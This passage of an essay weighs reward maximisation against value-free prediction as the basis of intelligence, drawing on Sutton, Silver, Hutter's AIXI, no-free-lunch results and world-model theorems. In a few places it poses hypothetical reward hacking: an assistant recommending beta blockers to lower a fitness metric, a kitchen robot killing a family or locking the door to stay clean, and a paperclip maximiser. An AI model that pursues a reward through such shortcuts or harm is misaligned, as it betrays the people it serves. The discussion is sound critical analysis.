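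Sutton gave Patel the same account when Patel raised the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game. Sutton replied that the developers had never aimed to build one agent that played all the games, and that for a person, chess and Atari games are just different states of the one world she lives in.

The hypothesis explains why an agent needs to generalise, but not how it does so. An animal that eats a poisonous fruit because it looks like a safe one gets a low reward. The animal can learn from this that it generalised badly, but not which resemblance it should have relied on. It needs an inductive bias to work that out, and the hypothesis does not specify where the bias comes from.

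Reward also changes what counts as generalising well. Suppose that one rustle in a hundred is a predator, and that a squirrel loses 1 unit of reward by running away and 1,000 by getting caught. Ignoring a rustle loses it 10 units on average, so it should run every time, even though the prediction "every rustle is a predator" would be wrong 99% of the time. But the best policy still depends on accurately predicting how likely a predator is, because if only one rustle in ten thousand were a predator, the squirrel should stay and eat.

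### What prediction leaves out

Silver and colleagues accept that unsupervised learning and prediction may be effective ways to understand experience. But they object that these "do not provide a principle for action selection", and so can't be enough by themselves for goal-oriented intelligence. A squirrel could predict where every nut will be tomorrow and still starve, because predicting where the nuts will be doesn't make it go there. They object similarly to the theory that brains work to minimise surprise, arguing that people couldn't direct such a system toward whatever goal they chose, and that it might lack abilities a particular goal requires, such as the tactical skill to checkmate an opponent.

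This is a persuasive argument that prediction is not sufficient, though much depends on the words "goal-oriented". Kazachenko could accept all of it and still reply that the intelligence lies in the prediction.

A predictor can also act without any reward by predicting what a competent person would do and then doing it. Silver and colleagues treat this as supervised learning and argue that it is limited. A learner that mimics people can't pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and a fixed collection of data helps mainly with problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. For example, they say that data on squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. That is true of squirrel data alone, but less clearly true of a library that also contains engineering manuals, since a learner could combine the two. They allow for some generalisation of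 this kind but expect it to be imperfect in complex environments, and only experiments can show how imperfect it is.

### Nothing right to say

Sutton made a more radical objection in his interview with Patel. He argued that an agent that keeps learning needs some way to tell, during its normal operation, whether it got something right. A language model in a conversation gets no feedback on whether a different reply would have been better. Without a goal, Sutton concluded, "There's no right thing to say." He therefore refused to count pretraining as prior knowledge, because a prior belief is a first guess at the truth and he thought there was no truth here to guess at. He also rejected next-token prediction as the missing goal, calling it "not a substantive goal".

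But Sutton mentions two sources of ground truth, reward and what happens next. Anyone who predicts an event can wait to see whether it happens. On his account, a child who expects a duck to come out from behind the reeds is right or wrong whatever she wants. So his argument counts against learning to predict what people write as a substitute for learning what follows from one's own actions, but not really against value-free prediction.

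Patel replied that one can ask a language model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user said something else, in the sense that it wouldn't change as a result. Patel then described how a model working on a mathematics problem notices that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton repeated that the model makes no adjustment when something unexpected happens. Finally, Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond.

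Patel is right about training. During pretraining, the network adjusts when it predicts badly, and because transcripts of conversations contain replies, it learns something about how people respond, although only to other people. Sutton is largely right about use, because once developers have fixed the weights, a wrong guess about a user can influence the rest of the conversation but does not change the network.

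Patel's best reply was that developers can add a goal afterwards. He said a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad does seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world works from the consequences of its actions. After that concession, his objection applies mainly to base models, and it doesn't explain why developers shouldn't start from one.

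When Patel pressed him on this, Sutton said that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad, but in practice it always had been, because researchers get locked into it and then lose to people whose methods make better use of growing computing power. He made the same case in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". This claim about researchers' habits may be good advice about research strategy, but it doesn't show that pretraining teaches a model nothing.

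Patel also asked how an agent could learn from a reward that arrives once in ten years, like the payout from a start-up. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he invented. The agent learns a value function, which predicts the long-term outcome from the current situation. Suppose a chess player puts her chance of winning at 0.5, takes a piece, and now puts it at 0.7. The rise of 0.2 reinforces the move immediately, before the game ends. So even reinforcement learning relies heavily on prediction. That prediction isn't value-free, however, because the value function predicts reward.

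### Why current networks generalise poorly

Sutton also told Patel that deep learning generalises poorly, and he blamed the training method, gradient descent. It repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the examples it has seen. If several solutions fit those examples, Sutton said, nothing in the method favours the one that will work on new cases. As evidence, he said that networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. When networks do generalise well, he said, it is because researchers adjusted the design until it worked.

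Patel objected that models that once struggled with basic arithmetic can now solve olympiad problems, and that coding models are getting better at choosing among the many designs that meet a specification. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what information such models had beforehand. He added that if only one solution fits all the problems, finding it doesn't count as generalisation.

Sutton overstates his case when he says that nothing in gradient descent helps with new cases. Suppose a model adds up two weights, both starting at zero, and its only training example requires a total of 2. Weights of 2 and 0 would work, as would 100 and −98, but gradient descent raises both equally and ends at 1 and 1. The method therefore leads to some solutions rather than others, in this case small and even weights, though whether that helps on new cases depends on the problem. Sutton's criticism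 also doesn't favour reward over prediction, because deep networks that learn from rewards generally use gradient descent too, and he told Patel that he doesn't see good transfer anywhere.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton turned these ideas into a programme for building AI. They argue that high-quality human data are running out, and that no amount of them would contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by running experiments, which a system that only studied their writings couldn't have done. Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements.

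Their proposed agent would have one long stream of experience, instead of short conversations with little carried over between them. It would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through dialogue. It would plan with a world model, an internal model that predicts the consequences of its actions. It might also reason in ways quite unlike human thought.

The most distinctive part of Silver and Sutton's proposal is that rewards should be "grounded", meaning that they measure consequences. At present a person often judges a model's answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the judge underrates. People can still supply grounded rewards, as long as they report what happened. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who only reads the recipe and approves of it does not.

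Silver and Sutton concede that one fixed reward doesn't seem to suit an assistant that users can direct. They suggest a neural network that chooses the reward to fit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for someone learning Spanish it might use exam results. The network would adjust its choice over time based on the user's satisfaction. This should help when an agent games its reward. If an assistant lowered a user's resting heart rate by recommending beta blockers, the user could complain, and the network would change the reward.

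However, the network has to understand what people mean by "fitter" before it can choose a reward, and today language models get that understanding mainly from human text. The proposal may therefore depend on the pretraining it is meant to leave behind. One of its main examples, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, also began with human data. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

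Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying to do without that start by using reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the approach will work. But if the company builds such a system, it will be a much cleaner test of the conjecture than a language model with some reinforcement learning added.

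### Can one number stand for several goals?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that reward can drive intelligence but deny that a single number is an adequate reward. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and much else. Silver and colleagues say that a reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some reasonable compromises never score highest, whatever the weights.

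For example, suppose a squirrel can spend the day in one of three places. The first has 10 units of food and no water, the second has 10 units of water and no food, and the third has 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the places score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. A squirrel that picks the highest score therefore never chooses the third place, which is the only one where it could survive for long.

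But a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It could be the smaller of the two totals, food or water, which gives scores of 0, 0 and 4. This works even though the squirrel can't eat and drink at the same moment, because the environment can keep running totals and, at each step, give a reward equal to any increase in the smaller one. Over the day, these rewards add up to the smaller total. Silver and colleagues let the environment depend on the whole history, so their framework allows this. Vamplew and colleagues also observe that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry. The framework can account for this too, because hunger is part of the environment that sets the reward.

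Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about absolute priorities. Suppose a designer wants a car to prefer any gain in safety to any gain in speed. If safety comes in whole steps and speed never exceeds 100, she can multiply safety by 101 and add the speed. If safety varies continuously, no single score will work, because each level of safety would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the speeds, and there are more levels than non-overlapping intervals. It is doubtful that anyone wants such a car, since it would probably stay parked to avoid any risk. The argument is also mainly a problem for Sutton's older hypothesis about which goals a reward can express. Pursuing a single goal that a number does express might still require every intelligent ability.

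Their objection about generalising to new tasks is stronger. Suppose a delivery robot has a short route that takes 10 minutes and 5 units of energy, and a long route that takes 15 minutes and 2 units. If each minute and each unit costs 1, the short route costs 15 and the long one 17. If the price of energy then triples, the costs become 25 and 21. A robot that kept separate records of time and energy can switch to the long route at once, but one that learned only the totals has to learn the new totals from scratch.

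Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent learns from all its observations, including time and energy. When they consider whether reward carries too little information to learn from, they say that an agent may also predict its observations and use the predictions to plan. That is a good answer, but they would be conceding that the robot can adapt to its new goal because it knows things about the routes that didn't depend on the old one. This is very close to what advocates of value-free learning have in mind.

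### Could the hypothesis fail?

Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success in achieving them, then saying that maximising reward produces intelligence adds no information. He compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

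Roitblat also recalls Noam Chomsky's attack on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain language by past rewards. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that something about the painting was linked to a past reward for saying so. If they had said "hideous" instead, he could have explained it equally well in the same way. Silver and colleagues say their view differs from behaviourism because their agents can build and use internal states. That is a real difference, but it doesn't make their hypothesis any easier to refute.

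The charge of circularity is fair to the general statement but less fair to the examples. If an agent rewarded only for pebbles learned to understand tides, that would be a significant discovery. But its failure to do so would prove very little. Silver and colleagues could say that the environment didn't demand such knowledge, or that the learning algorithm was too weak, since they allow that a good agent may need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". A proper test would have to specify in advance the environment, reward, algorithm, amount of training, and which abilities should appear.

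Silver and colleagues argue that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must develop perception, language and the social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Vamplew and colleagues have a similar worry about the pebble collector, which reminds them of the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

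These are serious objections to building such agents, but a robot that could outwit a whole family would have to be intelligent. A better counterexample is a less intelligent robot that locks the kitchen door, which could keep the kitchen clean without any language or social intelligence. Glukhov also notes that plants are the most successful type of organism on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Both live in the same rich natural world as squirrels and face the same pressure to reproduce, but neither has a brain. A simple reward in a rich environment therefore isn't enough to guarantee intelligence, because the agent may have an easier way to get the reward.

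Roitblat's other main objection is that rewards select among the actions an agent already produces and can't create new ones. A mouse in a cave, he says, doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. An agent can create new behaviour by combining old actions at random, but this can be extremely slow. If it types letters at random and gets a reward only for one particular ten-letter word, it faces 26¹⁰ possibilities, or about 141 trillion. With a reward for each correct letter in turn, it would need at most 260 attempts. So either somebody has to provide rewards along the way, or the agent must already know something about words. Roitblat makes the same point about the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules and a method of searching through moves.

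### Serving reward and learning from reward

An ability can help achieve a goal without having been learned by pursuing that goal. Accountants help a firm make a profit, but they learned arithmetic at school, before the firm started paying them. Similarly, memory helps a squirrel eat, but it doesn't follow that the squirrel acquired its memory, or what it remembers, by getting food.

The squirrel might have inherited a habit of burying nuts at the foot of trees. It might have learned the layout of the wood by noticing what it passed, before it had buried anything there. Or it might have dug in many places and gone back to the ones where it found food. In each case its abilities help it get food, so the example supports the hypothesis. But the squirrel learned where to look from reward only in the last case, so the example doesn't support the conjecture about learning by trial and error.

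Silver and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They describe the hypothesis as "agnostic to the nature of the agent", and they say that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to escape a lion before it has had a chance to learn. Glukhov similarly thinks that a kitchen robot must know before it starts work that it shouldn't kill anyone. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn under their conjecture, and their practical evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robots that grip objects.

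Even if natural selection acts as a reward, the brains it produces need not learn by pursuing reward. Negrinho points out that natural selection works much like a reward, and an advocate of reward might conclude that inherited abilities came from reward too. Silver and colleagues do treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal. But evolution gave animals hunger and thirst, which are not desires for offspring, because animals with those drives left more offspring. It could equally have given them brains that learn by value-free prediction, for the same reason.

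Reward might still affect such learning by determining what is worth predicting. Silver and colleagues point out that a rich environment contains far more potential knowledge than an agent can hold. An early human in the Arctic needed to know about polar bears and ice, and one in Africa about lions and savannah. Experience makes much of this selection, since people in the Arctic don't encounter lions. But a squirrel in a single wood could study either the patterns in the bark or the places from which jays watch it bury nuts, and the jays matter more only because the squirrel wants to keep the nuts. A squirrel that cared only about prediction would study whichever it could learn to predict better.

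## What theorems show about prediction, reward and generalisation

Any learner, whatever its goals, has to choose between patterns that fit everything it has seen so far. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this. His method is value-free because it uses no labels or rewards. Theorists have since shown what changes when such a learner also has goals.

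### Weighting explanations by their length

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next house is probably number 4, but the street might be numbered by primes (counting 1 as a prime), in which case it is number 5. Both explanations fit, and Solomonoff's method keeps both but gives more weight to the shorter one.

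An explanation here is a computer program that prints the data so far and then carries on. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2^−ℓ. If counting upward took 10 bits and listing primes took 15, counting would get 32 times the weight. The weight of some data x is the total over all programs whose output starts with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The probability that the next digit is a 1 is then ξ(x1)/ξ(x). As the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), ξ(x) is also the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, would print x if someone fed it coin flips.

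If the data come from a program of 1,000 bits, a learner that uses this method and always guesses the digit with more weight behind it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data go on. Each wrong guess eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, and it started with a weight of 2^−1000, so the total can halve at most 1,000 times.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for data that involve chance. Let μ be the true probabilities and K(μ) their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes them. The expected sum of the squared differences between ξ's predictions and μ's, over all time, is at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ) plus a constant. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the first term is about 347. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many predictions, the differences must shrink toward zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff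 Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

Hutter also gives a bound for people who act on the predictions. Suppose each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1, and someone who knew the true probabilities would lose 100,000 in total over a million decisions. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, someone using Solomonoff's predictions would lose at most about 18,000 more. The bound holds for any losses in that range, and the predictions can be made without knowing them. This is a strong point in favour of value-free learning, because one goal-free predictor can serve every goal almost as well as the true probabilities would.

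But the bound only covers decisions that don't affect what happens next, such as bets on the weather. Also, nobody can run the method exactly, because no program can compute all the weights in finite time.

### Adding reward to the predictor

Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a reward. The programs now describe environments, which take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI keeps every program q that fits its history and chooses the policy p, or plan of action, that maximises

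Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the total future reward that p would get if q were the true environment.

Suppose a squirrel has only two such programs left. A 10-bit program predicts that digging will yield 3 nuts under the oak and 2 under the beech. A 12-bit program predicts none under the oak and 10 under the beech. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the oak scores 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 12 and the beech 4 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 18. The squirrel digs under the beech, even though the more likely program predicts more nuts under the oak.

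Prediction and reward are separate parts of this formula. The weights come entirely from prediction, so someone could change the agent's reward without changing how it learns. Hutter observes that before he adds reward, his agent and its environment are symmetrical, two programs exchanging symbols. He breaks the symmetry by giving only the agent a reward to maximise, because people will eventually be part of the agent's environment and will want to tell it what is good.

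Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the same ideas into a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to mean "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measured it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum covers every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward π can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simpler environments get more weight. If three environments have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others has an intelligence of about 0.03, while a generalist that scores 0.5 in all three has about 0.20. Nobody can calculate the full sum exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard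 to turn the measure into a practical test.

On this definition, something that predicts perfectly but never acts on its predictions isn't very intelligent. That doesn't refute Kazachenko, since Legg and Hutter chose to measure reward. Hutter also treats sequence prediction as the special case of his framework in which the goal is to guess correctly.

### Same beliefs, different bets

A much smaller version of the calculation shows what reward adds. Suppose a machine prints 1s and 0s, and the chance of a 1 is either 0.9 or 0.5, with both hypotheses equally likely at the start. It prints three 1s, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first hypothesis and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. The first hypothesis now has probability 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85, so the chance that the next digit is a 1 is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

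Ann can accept a bet that wins her £1 if the next digit is a 1 and loses her £1 if it's a 0. Ben's bet has the opposite payoffs. They have seen the same digits and agree that the probability of a 1 is 0.84. Ann accepts because she expects to gain 68p, while Ben refuses because he would expect to lose 68p. Since their predictions are the same, the payoffs must explain why they act differently. But they both needed the predictions to choose sensibly.

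So far the data have been free, so learning could come first and goals afterwards. Now suppose the machine hasn't printed anything yet, and looking at a practice digit costs 2p. Whether or not she looks, Ann can then buy a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if the digit after that is a 1. Without looking, she puts the chance of a 1 at 0.7, so she expects to break even on the ticket. If she looks and sees a 1, the chance rises to about 0.757, and buying the ticket gives an expected gain of 5.7p. If she sees a 0, the chance falls to about 0.567 and she doesn't buy it. She has a 0.7 chance of seeing a 1, so looking is worth 0.7 × 5.7p, or about 4p, which is more than the 2p it costs.

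Ben can buy the same ticket for 40p. He should buy it whatever the practice digit shows, so he gains nothing by looking and doesn't look. Ann and Ben now have different data, and therefore different beliefs, because they faced different prices.

A value-free learner can still measure how much it would learn from an observation. The practice digit gives about 0.15 bits of information about which hypothesis is true, for both Ann and Ben. But the learner cannot decide whether that information is worth 2p. Animals face a similar trade-off in almost everything they learn, because they cannot spend the same time watching something else. When observation uses up money or time, a system can learn first and get its goals later only if something else decides what it observes.

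### Every learner needs a bias

Solomonoff's learner succeeds because it favours short programs. If it treated all binary sequences as equally likely, it couldn't learn at all. 1110 would be as likely as 1111, so three 1s would be no evidence about the fourth digit.

David Wolpert generalised this in the 1990s with the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible worlds, weighted equally, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. A learner that expects patterns to continue gains in some worlds exactly what it loses in others. With William Macready, Wolpert proved a similar theorem about searching for the best solution to a problem, so learning from reward doesn't avoid this limit, and both sides in the dispute need an inductive bias.

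It isn't even clear what having no bias would mean. Someone who knows nothing about the machine could treat all sequences as equally likely, but then she would still give the next digit a 0.5 chance of being 1 after seeing three 1s. If she instead treated all long-run proportions of 1s as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s successes in n trials, would give a chance of 4/5. Both assumptions sound neutral, but only the second lets her learn from experience.

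### Factors that unlabelled data can't separate

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a limit specific to learning without labels, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A disentangled representation describes data by the separate factors that produced them. For pictures of ducks, it might have one number for size and another for how dark the feathers are.

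Suppose size and darkness vary independently, each following the same bell curve around an average of zero. Then (size + darkness)/√2 and (size − darkness)/√2 also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws ducks from size and darkness can therefore be rewritten to use this scaled sum and difference instead, and it will produce exactly the same range of pictures. This means a learner can't tell from the pictures which pair of factors is the real one. If it recovers size and darkness, it does so by luck or because something other than the data favoured that answer.

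Locatello and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist whenever there are at least two independent factors. The problem remains even with infinite data, according to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), so a learner needs some form of supervision or an inductive bias. The theorem only covers independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests that a similar result should hold for others. It also concerns arbitrary data, and real pictures may have further structure that leads some learners to the right factors in practice.

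Both descriptions predict the pictures equally well, which limits the damage to Kazachenko's position. If intelligence is prediction, the learner has lost nothing. The choice of description matters to someone who wants to use the factors, for example to pick out large ducks whatever their colour. A few labels would help the learner find the natural description, and an experiment might too. Dyeing a duck changes one number in the natural description and both numbers in the other, so a learner that assumes actions have simple effects has a reason to prefer the natural one.

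### Priors that stop an agent from learning

A preference for short programs depends on the choice of machine that runs them, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. If translating between two machines takes a program of 500 bits, switching machines raises the limit on mistakes by about 500. That increase could be large, but it doesn't grow with the amount of data.

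*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such protection. Its best example is the "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always staying in the nest, there is a choice of machine that makes one particular environment very likely. This environment looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates.

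Suppose the agent considers this environment ten times as likely as all the normal ones together, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leaving the nest then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent will stay in the nest as long as it expects to average more than 0.1 there. While it stays, everything it sees fits the hostile environment and the normal ones equally well, so the odds remain ten to one and it never discovers its mistake.

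The mistake persists because the agent's goal keeps it from collecting the evidence that would correct it, as with Ben and his practice digit. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. A predictor that doesn't choose what it observes avoids this problem. But a curious learner that has to move its own sensor might have it, if it started with a prior that everything outside the nest was noise.

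Hutter had already pointed out that no bound like the one for passive decisions can hold for agents whose actions change what happens next. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to nothing, with no clue about which is which and no way back. An agent that already knows which door leads to reward will always get it, while any agent that doesn't know will get nothing in one of the two possible worlds, however well it learns afterwards.

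Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter measure is "entirely subjective". Changing the machine can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In the three-environment example, suppose a different machine gave the specialist's environment a complexity of 1 bit and the others 6 and 7 bits. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.26, which reverses their order.

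They mention several possible repairs to AIXI, including an extra drive to explore, as in knowledge-seeking agents. This would give AIXI, an ideal reward-seeker, some of the curiosity that Kazachenko recommends.

### Does the world favour short explanations?

The obvious reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that they give equal weight to all possible worlds, and most of those worlds have no patterns, unlike ours. Fewer than one binary sequence in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more, because there are too few short programs to generate the rest. In the actual world, seasons repeat and the same few physical laws seem to hold everywhere.

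*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the preference for simplicity as common sense, and as necessary for functioning normally in a world with countless conceivable explanations. Machine learning offers some practical support, because a complicated curve that passes through every noisy data point usually predicts new points badly. Researchers therefore penalise complexity.

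The treatise also derives the preference for short explanations from indifference. If every 100-bit program has equal weight, shorter explanations get more total weight because more of those programs implement them. When a 10-bit program already does the job, the other 90 bits can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ of the 100-bit programs behave identically. A 15-bit program has only 2⁸⁵ such copies, 32 times fewer. But this argument replaces indifference between sequences with indifference between programs for a chosen machine, and Leike and Hutter traced the problem to the choice of machine.

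*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as its basis. Another objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that past simplicity is evidence of future simplicity only if we already trust inferences from the past to the future. But everyone has to act on some expectation, and the preference for simplicity is best understood as an assumption about the world that has worked so far.

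### How much a goal-seeker has to know

If every agent that is good at reaching goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, the two definitions of intelligence are more closely related than they seem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. It considers an agent that can see the whole state of a finite environment with fixed rules, where it can get from any state to any other. For each goal made up of n steps or fewer, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

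The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a squirrel's jump to a certain branch succeeds 70% of the time. The squirrel is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by succeeding in at most k of its next 100 jumps or by succeeding in more than k, and its first action shows which it is aiming for. A competent squirrel will aim for more than k when k is 50 and for at most k when k is 90. It switches when k is around 70, so we can infer that the chance of success is about 0.7. Repeating this for every action in every state recovers a full model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

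If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.7, δ at 0.1 and n at 101, the error could be up to about 0.07. With n at 10,001, that falls to about 0.007. But for a rare event, with P at 0.001 and n at 101, the error could be nearly five times P, so an agent can be quite capable without knowing much about unlikely events.

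Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents had trained on records of random movement, collected without any goal.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment, provided δ is below one half.

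In an opposing line of work, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's model only has to be right where it affects value. Suppose a path leads a squirrel to the oak 70% of the time and to the beech 30% of the time, and each tree is worth 5. A model that puts these probabilities at 20% and 80% is badly wrong, but it still gives the path the correct value of 5, so it is equivalent to an accurate model for planning with these values.

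Such a model can even be the better choice. In several small tasks, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained to get values right led to better decisions than models trained to predict what happens next, especially when the models had little capacity. An agent that can't represent everything does worse if it uses its capacity on details that don't matter to it. This is good evidence against purely value-free learning for an agent with one fixed task.

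The results are compatible because they concern different numbers of goals. If the oak becomes worth 10 and the beech nothing, the true value of the path is 7, but the wrong model gives 2. Each additional set of values rules out more wrong models. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, if a model gets the value of every action right under ten independent sets of values, at most 1,000 of those probabilities remain undetermined. With twenty sets, all of them are determined.

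*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with a single reward, a model can give the right long-run value for every possible policy and still be wrong about things that don't affect reward, such as the background of an image. Planning with such a model nevertheless leads to optimal behaviour. Silver and Singh, who later argued that reward is enough, co-wrote both papers.

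So the more goals an agent has to serve, the more it needs knowledge that doesn't depend on any one of them. That supports the advocates of pattern discovery, since they are trying to explain generality. But the goals in Richens and colleagues' proof include some that a squirrel would have no reason to pursue, such as failing at a jump a certain number of times. A real agent has a limited range of goals, so its model can be incomplete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a similar view, that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

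Neither result shows how an agent should acquire its model. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, however it was trained. The agent might have learned its model through value-free prediction, or developed an accurate one because a long series of different rewards required it. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

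### Reward as expected observation

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, is meant to work without a separate reward. An agent has a probability distribution over its observations, and it acts to make its observations probable under that distribution. A squirrel that expects to be well fed looks for food because hunger would be surprising.

In a common version, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

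G = −(expected log probability of its observations under its preferences) − (expected information gain)

The first term serves as the reward. The second represents curiosity and favours plans that will teach the agent something about the state of the world. This helps to answer the objection that an agent avoiding surprise would stare at a blank wall.

We can translate a reward into this form by making the preferred probability of each observation proportional to e^reward. If being fed has a reward of 2 and being hungry has a reward of 0, the preferred probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose one plan feeds the squirrel with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. Their expected rewards are 1.6 and 1.0, and their expected log probabilities are about −0.53 and −1.13. The difference is 0.6 in both cases, so, leaving curiosity aside, the squirrel will choose the same plan under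 either measure.

The preferred distribution therefore now contains the values. They can't be ordinary predictions. If they were, a squirrel that had starved all winter would learn to expect hunger and be content with it. It looks for food only because it still expects to be fed despite the evidence. Something other than prediction, such as evolution or a designer, has to maintain that expectation.

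The change of notation does help, because it puts preferences and information in the same units. The agent can then decide whether a look is worth what it gives up to take it, which the purely value-free learner couldn't do for Ann's practice digit. But how much information the agent will give up for a reward depends on how strong its preferences are. If being fed were worth 4 instead of 2, the preferred probabilities would be about 0.98 and 0.02, and the squirrel would give up more information for the same meal. Two squirrels with the same knowledge of the wood could therefore make different choices between exploring and eating if one had stronger preferences.

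## How much information each kind of learning provides

Tests of the claim that most learning happens without labels or rewards usually measure information in bits. If a learner assigns an event probability p and the event happens, the learner gains −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss therefore provides 1 bit, and a 1-in-1,000 event about 10. By this measure, unsupervised learning provides vastly more information than learning from labels or rewards, but it is less clear how much the difference matters.

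### The cake

LeCun based his cake comparison on how many bits a machine has to predict in each kind of learning. He gave estimates in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from early 2017. In reinforcement learning, the cherry, the machine predicts a single number that it receives once in a while, or "a few bits for some samples". In supervised learning, the icing, it predicts a category or a few numbers, which amount to 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. In unsupervised learning, the sponge, it might predict the next frames of a video, which amount to millions of bits per sample.

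He thought the amount mattered because large networks have many connections to adjust. His slides quote an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so there are 10⁵ synapses to set for every second of life. Hinton reasoned that only perception supplies that much data. But his argument assumes that a network needs roughly as many pieces of data as it has connections, and artificial networks often learn well with far less data than that.

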